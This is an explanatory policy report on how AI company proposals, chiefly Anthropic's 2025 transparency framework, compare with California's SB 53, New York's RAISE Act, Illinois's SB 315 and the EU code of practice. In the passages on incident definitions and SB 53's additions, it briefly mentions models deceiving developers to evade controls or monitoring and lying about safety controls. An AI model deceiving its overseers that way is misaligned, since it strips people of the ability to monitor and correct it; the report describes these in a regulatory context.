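# How far company-written proposals have shaped enacted AI law

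## Company proposals and the laws they are compared with

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable artificial-intelligence models have published proposals for how governments should regulate them. In the twelve months from July 2025, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the safety of such models, and the European Union published a code of practice for their developers. The laws and the code include several company proposals, such as a duty to publish a plan for handling severe risks, but leave out others, such as government licences. The overlap could have arisen because companies supplied parts of the law, because legislators made existing company practice compulsory, or because both drew on the same earlier work. Some critics of the industry's role speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve itself instead of the public.

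### Company blueprints

A company blueprint is a published or circulated text in which an AI developer sets out what a law should contain. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* matters most for the state laws. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published it on 7 July 2025, when California's legislature was still working on its bill and New York's had just passed one. Anthropic wanted the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce severe risks, which Anthropic calls a "Secure Development Framework". It also wanted them to publish a system card with each model, summarising the model's tests, results and safeguards, and it wanted the law to ban lying about compliance with the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from a Washington think tank, covers this proposal but leaves out the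 frameworks of Google and OpenAI, because Anthropic addressed its text to legislators and published it while they were debating the main state bills.

Anthropic publicly argued that governments needed an interim measure because agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop, and that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing voluntary disclosures. It also argued against going much further, warning that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because methods for testing models go out of date within months. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) called transparency rules "a light-touch way to approach policy".

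Developers have commercial motives too. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law makes its competitors publish one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that much of the California law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow, which makes competition between them more even. It adds that OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law but stressed federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. A company that wants a national law has a reason to publish a draft of one.

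The five developers compared in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) want different rules. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator license the most capable models. Google prefers an industry-funded body, under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models. Meta rejects any review before release. OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits. In its second and broader blueprint, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic now favours an agency that could block a dangerous release. A law can therefore match one company's blueprint and contradict another's, so "what the industry asked for" is usually too broad a description to test laws against.

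### The four instruments

The three state laws share a set of terms that first appeared in full in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that develops such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help in making a biological weapon.

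A critical safety incident is an event that developers must report to the state. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

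Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to *Artificial intelligence models*, on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the bill was introduced on 7 January, six months before Anthropic published its proposal. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

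New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators then bring it closer to California's law. New York calls a follow-up law agreed in this way a chapter amendment. This one, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first text and replaced it with one whose definitions match California's almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislative history in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027.

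Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act reuses the California definitions and adds an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this is the first such mandate in the United States. Developers must register from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

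The EU's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Providers of those models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, three days after Anthropic published its proposal. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

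### A statute and a voluntary code

A statute binds every company that meets its definitions. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks SB 53 or its own published framework. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code, but providers must obey the AI Act, and the code is one accepted way to show that they do. Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, allows a provider of a systemic-risk model to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that carries more legal weight. A provider that relies on neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state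 representatives, accepted the code as adequate for this purpose on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

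The code could once have gained stronger legal force. The original *Article 56* of the AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", but the amended article no longer includes that wording. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amendment, the first substantive one to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. A company idea in the code therefore has less legal force than the same idea in SB 53, though it may change a signatory's conduct just as much.

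### Routes from a company to a law

A published text is the easiest route of company influence to study, because it has a date and fixed wording that anyone can compare with a bill. Testimony also leaves a record, though sometimes not a detailed one. In the opening findings of SB 53, for example, the California Legislature cites testimony from legislative hearings without naming any witness.

Private negotiation may leave no public record of who proposed what. In New York, the public can read the chapter amendment but cannot tell from it who asked for which clause. The same is true of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading AI companies signed in May 2024. CSIS judges that these "likely" came out of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit, and an outside analyst can hardly be more certain. Trade associations make proposals even harder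 to trace. When an association writes to a committee on behalf of thirty firms, a reader cannot tell whether its letter contains one member's draft or a compromise among all of them.

Company practice can also become law without any company proposing it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. It soon set an industry standard, according to the newsletter writer thehorseman (2025) in *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models*. Two years later, California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice. They also found that not every developer reported enough, so they made publication compulsory. Developers still write the frameworks themselves, so companies have written part of what the state can now enforce.

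### Outcomes and grades of evidence

A proposal can have one of four outcomes. It is *adopted* if the law contains the provision in substance as the company proposed it, and *adopted with changes* if the law keeps the mechanism but alters its scope, numbers or strength. For example, Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million, and SB 53 sets one of $500 million. A proposal is *dropped* if the law contains nothing of the kind. OpenAI and Microsoft favoured licensing in 2023, for example, but none of the four instruments includes it. A proposal is *inverted* if the law does the opposite of what the company asked, as when a company asks for a longer reporting deadline and legislators shorten it.

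These outcomes describe how well two texts fit. They leave open why the texts fit, and for that there are three grades of evidence.

*Documented attribution* means that an official paper names the company proposal as the source of a provision. California's records on SB 53 contain this kind of attribution, though to sources other than companies. A California State Assembly committee analysis says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", referring to the report of an expert group that Newsom had convened. The California Legislature's Senate floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Such a listing identifies who brought the bill forward, but not who wrote each clause.

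A *parallel*, in which the law and the company proposal contain the same provision but no record connects them, is weaker evidence of influence. A *common earlier source* is an older text from which both could have taken the provision, and finding one weakens the case for company influence. For example, the threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which CSIS describes as the reference point for most of the state bills.

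Matching words are weak evidence that a law was copied from a company's proposal. In an invented example, a ferry company publishes a safety proposal with the sentence "every vessel shall carry one life jacket per passenger and ten spare", and a year later the harbour town passes an ordinance with the same sentence. The town may have copied the company, but both may have copied an old coastguard manual, or the company may have seen the town's unpublished draft and proposed what it knew was coming. A committee note that named the company would help show which happened, and so would a distinctive error. If the company had misprinted "ten" as "tin" and the ordinance repeated the mistake, the manual would be an unlikely source.

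Matches with state laws are also easy to overcount. New York and Illinois reused California's definitions, so a clause that appears in all three statutes may have first been adopted in California and then copied by the other two states. Three matches with a company's blueprint would then count as one piece of evidence. The lack of a record of company influence is little evidence that there was none, since private negotiation is the route least likely to leave a record.

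### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

Two of the dates below, when the EU's rules on general-purpose models begin to apply and when the Commission can enforce them, come from *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft publishes a blueprint that proposes licences for the most capable models | Pielemeier and colleagues |
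| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | thehorseman |
| Autumn 2023 | President Biden issues his executive order on AI | CSIS |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul commitments | CSIS |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Brookings |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 | CSIS |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 enters California's legislature | FastDemocracy |
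| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Brookings |
| June 2025 | California's expert group publishes its final report | California State Assembly |
| 7 July 2025 | Anthropic publishes its transparency proposal | Anthropic |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the code of practice | European Commission |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board accept the code as adequate | Digital Policy Alert |
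| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | IDPC |
| 5 September 2025 | California's Assembly amends SB 53 | California Legislature |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | California Legislature |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, on condition of changes | *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Latham & Watkins |
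| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the rewritten RAISE Act | BillSponsor |
| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic |
| 6 July 2026 | Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315 | Dougherty |
| 27 July 2026 | The first substantive amendment to the AI Act enters into force | National Law Review |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models | IDPC |
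| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for "pacing the frontier" | Pielemeier and colleagues |
| December 2026 | SB 53 is still the only one of the three state laws in effect; the other two follow on 1 January 2027 | Latham & Watkins |

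## Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal beside the text of California's SB 53

Anthropic's proposal of 7 July 2025 consists of a blog post, which summarizes the idea in six short points, and a linked two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which is closer in form to a bill. Several provisions appear only in the outline, including civil penalties, a 30-day period to correct breaches, a named officer responsible for the safety framework, and internal procedures for whistleblowers. A comparison of SB 53 with the post alone would therefore miss some of what the law and Anthropic's proposal have in common.

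The table compares the two Anthropic documents, taken together, with the enacted statute. The last column shows how closely the texts match, but not where California got each provision.

| Provision | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers above a combination of thresholds, for example $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Adopted with changes |
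| Which risks count | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; significant harm from models that act against their developers' and users' intent | The same weapons; autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes; evasion of control; all subject to a minimum scale of harm | Adopted with changes |
| Safety framework | Write one, follow it and publish it | The same, with ten required topics and a yearly review | Adopted |
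| Redactions | Trade secrets, confidential business information, public safety, model security; with reasons | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties; with reasons | Adopted with changes |
| System cards | Publish one with each new model or substantial new capability | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; a system card can serve | Adopted |
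| False statements | No intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework | No materially false or misleading statements about compliance or about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception | Adopted with changes |
| Self-certification | Certify compliance publicly | None | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Describe internal channels and protection from retaliation; rely on existing law | New statutory rights and an anonymous internal channel | Adopted with changes |
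| Penalties | Civil penalties for material violations, no amount given | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Adopted with changes |
| Chance to correct a breach | 30 days | None | Dropped |
| Updating the rules | Periodic review of the thresholds | Yearly recommendations from a state department to the legislature | Adopted with changes |

### Who is bound, and for which risks

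Both texts spare small companies, but they use different tests. Anthropic's proposal would cover a company that met either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold, so a laboratory with almost no sales could still be covered if it spent $1 billion a year. Anthropic offered its dollar figures as examples from internal discussion and invited start-ups to comment on them. California's legislators kept the revenue test but not the spending test.

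The difference matters for a developer that earns, for example, $300 million a year and spends $2 billion on research. It would meet both of the example thresholds in Anthropic's proposal. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It must still publish a basic report with each model and report critical safety incidents, but the statute's section on fines names only large frontier developers. A parent company's revenue counts towards the $500 million under the affiliate rule, which narrows the gap, but an independent, well-funded laboratory could stay below that threshold for years. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) adopts California's $500 million revenue figure and restores the $1 billion research test alongside it.

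Anthropic's 2025 proposal left the computing-power threshold open and listed other measures that could help define a frontier model, including computing cost and evaluation scores. SB 53 uses computing power alone. It counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. When it endorsed the bill on 8 September, Anthropic (2025) called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

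The two lists of risks overlap most on weapons. Anthropic's proposal names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and SB 53 covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing such weapons. Anthropic's other category is a model that causes significant harm by acting autonomously against the intent of its developers and users. If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank and leaves it to work, the case fits that category poorly because the agent is doing what he intended. SB 53 covers the case if the potential harm is large enough, because the statute includes cyberattacks carried out with "no meaningful human oversight", regardless of what the user intended.

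California's definition is also narrower because it counts a risk only above thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, whereas Anthropic wrote "significant harm" and gave no number. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The act excludes some risks, including those from information already publicly available in substantially similar form and those from lawful activity of the federal government.

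### What developers must publish

The two texts match most closely on the safety framework. Both require the developer to write and publish its own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Neither sets a standard that the account must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two days before the final vote, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

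The required contents differ more than the basic duty. Anthropic's list is mostly administrative. The framework would have to identify the models it applies to, name the responsible corporate officer and describe how employees can raise concerns, and the company would keep old versions for at least five years. California's ten topics have more to do with engineering and operations. Large developers must describe, among other things, how they:

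- set the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- use outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- respond to critical safety incidents;
- manage risks from models that only their own staff use.

A duty to describe how a developer uses outside parties is weaker than a duty to use them, and the same is true of every other item on the list. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's proposal had asked only that each framework address how its developer would modify it.

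SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report, but they can comply by including the required information in a system card, a format the industry already used. All frontier developers must state basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. Anthropic's proposal also called for summaries of testing procedures, results and safeguards. In its September endorsement, Anthropic argued that developers should have to give more detail about tests and safeguards than the bill required, but the enacted law did not add this requirement.

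Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 have similar redaction rules. Both let a developer withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, and both require the published version to explain what was left out and why. Anthropic's proposal also protects "confidential business information", a looser category than trade secrets that SB 53 does not include. SB 53 adds national security and compliance with other laws as grounds for redaction, and it requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years.

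SB 53's clearest omission is self-certification. Anthropic wanted each developer to state publicly that it was complying with its own framework, and to confirm separately, before releasing a model, that it had put the framework into practice. SB 53 requires neither. The omission matters less because the statute lets the Attorney General fine a large developer for breaking its framework. A certificate would still have helped with proof, since the company would have committed itself in writing before anything went wrong.

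### One rule followed from proposal to statute

Anthropic worded its proposed rule against false statements in two ways, one of which may be stricter. In its post, it proposed making it illegal for a laboratory "to lie about its compliance with its framework", and said this would focus enforcement on "purposeful misconduct". In its outline, it proposed a ban on "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance. The outline's wording is ambiguous, because if "intentionally" applies only to "false", a company could break the rule by making a misleading statement without intending to mislead.

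SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

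A hypothetical company, Larkfield, illustrates how the versions differ. Larkfield earns $2 billion a year and trains frontier models. In its published framework, it promises that before releasing any new model, staff will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. Nobody runs the test on one model, but its system card states that Larkfield followed the framework.

If the executives knew the test was missing, they lied about compliance, which every version covers. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the false statement and could treat the missing test as a separate violation, since Larkfield also broke its framework. Under Anthropic's outline, the company would first have had 30 days to correct the breach. Anthropic did not explain how that would work for a lie, but on a literal reading, Larkfield could have avoided a penalty by retracting the statement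 after someone caught it.

Now suppose that a testing contractor had deceived the executives by sending them a signed report on a test it never ran, and they had no reason to doubt it. They did not lie, so the rule in Anthropic's post would not apply to them, though a strict reader of the outline might call the system card materially misleading. California's good-faith exception would protect the statement about the test, but Larkfield could still be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, because it promised a test and released the model without one.

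The versions differ most in how they treat carelessness. Suppose the executives sincerely believed that staff had run the test, but an email announcing its cancellation had sat unread in their inboxes for a month. Under the post's wording, they would not be liable, because this is not purposeful misconduct. The California exception requires a statement to be both honest and reasonable, and a court could well find their false statement honest but unreasonable, which would make Larkfield liable.

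The statute also covers statements unrelated to compliance. If Larkfield ran the test and followed its framework fully, but then told a newspaper that the model could not help with biological weapons when the results suggested that it could, California's wider ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply. Anthropic's rule would not, because the company had not lied about its framework.

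The good-faith exception brings the statute closer to Anthropic's idea of punishing only deliberate wrongdoing, but legislators appear to have added it in response to the bill's opponents rather than Anthropic's proposal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exception among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the same analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

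### Whistleblowers, penalties and updates

Anthropic's post presented its proposed ban on lying about compliance with safety promises as a protection for whistleblowers too. California already forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports what he or she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. If a company's safety promises have no legal force, that protection may not cover an engineer who reveals that the company broke them. Once lying about compliance is illegal, the existing law covers an employee who reports the lie.

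California took this route and also added a chapter to its Labor Code protecting employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. An employee who sues need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

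These new rights belong only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovers that the system card is false does not qualify, but the statute expressly preserves the older whistleblower law for such people. Their protection works much as Anthropic had described, since the false statement is illegal and the general law protects any employee who reports it.

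The bill's drafters also connected the two subjects closely. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) compares versions of the bill. In an earlier version, the internal reporting channel covered dangers from catastrophic risk and false statements about managing it. The final version extends the channel to any violation of the act. Anthropic's account of its proposal also changed. In December 2025 Anthropic summarised the proposal as including a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. The July post had no such ban, and the outline would only have required a company to describe its protections against retaliation. By December, Newsom had signed SB 53, which included a ban on retaliation due to take effect on 1 January.

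Anthropic proposed penalties but left their size to legislators. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, although penalties for several violations could add up. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The statute omits the 30 days that Anthropic proposed giving companies to correct a violation, so a company that corrects one quickly must rely on the Attorney General or a court to take that into account.

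Both texts provide for reviews to keep the rules up to date. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consult industry and others and recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can adopt a change, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. In July Anthropic had asked for periodic review of the thresholds without saying who should decide. When it endorsed the bill in September, it went further and called for regulators who could update the rules as the technology changed. Legislators had just removed a power of that kind from the bill, and they did not restore it.

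### What California added

Neither Anthropic document mentions incident reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

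SB 53 requires developers to disclose dangerous deception by a model. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, describes this requirement as a world first. In the office's example, a developer running routine tests catches a model lying about how well its safety controls work, and must report the lie if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Lies that researchers deliberately provoke are exempt, which keeps ordinary safety research out of the reporting system.

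The second addition covers companies' internal use of their models. Anthropic tied its proposed duties to deployment, but a company can use a new model internally for months before release, for instance to write code or run experiments. California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. A developer that does no such assessment has no summary to send, but its published framework must still explain how it assesses and manages these risks.

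SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and others access to computing power. The consortium has 14 members, drawn from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical experts. It is to design the cluster, report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. Anthropic's proposal contains nothing similar, and the CalCompute provisions do not affect the duties of AI developers.

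Finally, the act bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules, from 2025 onwards, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Developers benefit from having one set of rules within the state, but Anthropic's July documents do not include this provision either.

### Whether the law changes much

In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It gave its own Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as examples and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, likewise said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that companies compete on equal terms.

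Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and no minimum standard for what a framework must promise. A company could, it said, publish a framework saying in effect that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers because it thinks them unimportant, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group quoted Newsom, who had signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". It was mainly objecting to a proposal to model a federal law on SB 53, and it accepted that the act was a good first step for a state.

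The statute's text supports most of this criticism. Under SB 53, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty to reduce it unless its own framework promises to do so. Supporters point to the law's incentives. In December Anthropic wrote that companies could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. That claim is compatible with the critics' point about new policies, since a company may weaken its framework but must publish and justify the change within 30 days. Until it does, the state can hold it to the old version.

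Companies' voluntary practice was also patchier than the word "formalise" suggests. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the bill required policies and model cards that most of the companies already shared, "albeit inconsistently". Most of them had also signed the EU code of practice, which obliges them to prepare such documents but not to publish them in full. For a developer that already shared these documents consistently, the framework duty therefore adds legal force but little new work. The incident reports, internal-use summaries and new whistleblower rights are harder to describe as existing practice, and they also have the weakest parallels in Anthropic's proposal.

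Making promises legally enforceable can change what companies promise. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, not as the text for the state to enforce. Anthropic says the voluntary policy may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. California defines a framework broadly, and a determined Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy also qualifies. Even if it doesn't, misleading statements about it could fall under the law's ban on false claims about managing catastrophic risk. Still, a company that can choose which of its promises are enforceable by fines has a reason to keep the more ambitious ones out of its compliance document.

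### What a comparison of texts can show

Researchers who study copied legislation require stronger evidence than a table of similar provisions. Much of their evidence comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group founded in 1973 that brings companies together with state legislators, most of them Republicans. Its task forces write model bills, complete texts that legislators can introduce with few changes. By ALEC's count, legislators introduced 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009, and states enacted 115 of them.

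Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, combined leaked ALEC documents with a survey of state legislators, both from 1995. He found that ALEC bills were more likely to become law where legislators had fewer resources and spent less time on legislation, and where conservatives governed. He also had evidence of authorship beyond textual resemblance. ALEC's senior director of policy had acknowledged that companies and outside lawyers were among those who wrote most of the bills. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled taking ideas from ALEC meetings back to Wisconsin, where he would "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own.

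Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later extended the method to whole legislatures. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They trained a classifier on examples to separate bills that shared a model bill's specific language from bills that shared only its concepts. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8 percent of the total) and 1,573 enacted ones (about 0.7 percent) from the model bills.

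In a 2019 investigation with the Center for Public Integrity, journalists at USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic searched nearly a million bills from eight years for copied wording. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, more than 2,100 of which became law. They acknowledged that the search could not detect a bill that reworded a model's idea. Where they could, the reporters also looked for documents. In Wisconsin, the office of the Assembly's speaker had emailed a model bill on campus speech to the legislature's drafting staff and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills. Five insisted that a bill was their own work although several of its passages matched a model almost word for word, so a legislator's denial does not prove that a bill was original.

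SB 53 shares little wording with Anthropic's proposal. The proposal is two pages long and the act is sixteen, and the longest run of words they have in common appears to be "assess and mitigate catastrophic risks", a stock phrase in the field. Anthropic's own label, "Secure Development Framework", does not appear in the statute. However, the lack of shared wording is weaker evidence against influence here than it would be for an ALEC bill, because Anthropic published principles and left the drafting to others, and a legislature could accept all of those principles without reusing a sentence.

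SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal share several concepts, mainly the published framework, the system card and the ban on false statements. Shared concepts are good evidence of borrowing only if they are unusual, and Anthropic itself said that leading developers already produced frameworks and system cards. SB 53 has none of the proposal's more distinctive parts, which are the named officer, the public certificate, the 30 days to correct a breach and the $1 billion spending test. A drafter working from the proposal would probably have kept at least one of these. Their absence is moderate evidence that the bill's drafters did not use the proposal as a source, though Anthropic may have influenced the bill in other ways.

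General evidence about legislative copying weakly supports the same conclusion. Legislators rely on business drafts most where they lack time and staff, and California has a full-time legislature with professional committee staff. But even a well-staffed committee may need outside expertise on frontier AI, and much of that expertise is inside the companies.

The dates alone don't establish whether Anthropic's proposal influenced SB 53. The bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments by the bill's author on 8 July, one day after Anthropic published its proposal. A day is very little time to turn a blog post into legislative text, but Anthropic could have shared its ideas with the author's office earlier, or it could have seen the amendments coming.

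## What California's legislative record says about who changed SB 53

A comparison of Anthropic's proposal with the enacted SB 53 does not show anything legislators added and later removed. The bill went through eight versions between January and September 2025. In analyses written during that period, legislative staff described each text, often gave reasons for amendments, and printed letters from supporters and opponents. They connected one provision, the revenue threshold, to Anthropic's proposal. They also listed more than a dozen changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns, but did not say which opponent had asked for which change.

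### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency law

For its first six months, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and with CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May. Most of the duties in today's act date from 8 July, when Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill in the Assembly. He added requirements for a safety framework (then called a "safety and security protocol"), a report with each new model, and the reporting of critical safety incidents. The new text covered every company that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, whatever its revenue, and left the size of the fines blank.

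On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the new text. Its analysis for that hearing lists amendments that Wiener had agreed to, most of which made the bill stricter. These amendments entered the bill the next day. On 29 August the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, approved SB 53 with further changes, which appeared in the 2 September text. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September.

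Open States, a public database of state legislation, lists no amended version of the bill after 5 September, only the official copies that followed the final votes and the governor's signature. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, according to LegiScan, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 the next day. No senator had voted against the bill in May, before it contained the transparency duties. Newsom signed it on 29 September. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as good for both public safety and innovation.

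A California governor can sign or veto a bill like SB 53 but cannot edit it, so anyone who influenced its wording, inside or outside government, had done so by 5 September. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill three days later.

The table follows nine provisions through the three texts in which they changed most.

| Provision | 8 July | 17 July | 5 September, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
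| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | Blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Time to correct a breach | None | 30 days, for a first minor breach | None |
| False statements about following one's own framework | No specific ban | Banned | Banned, with a good-faith exception |
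| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
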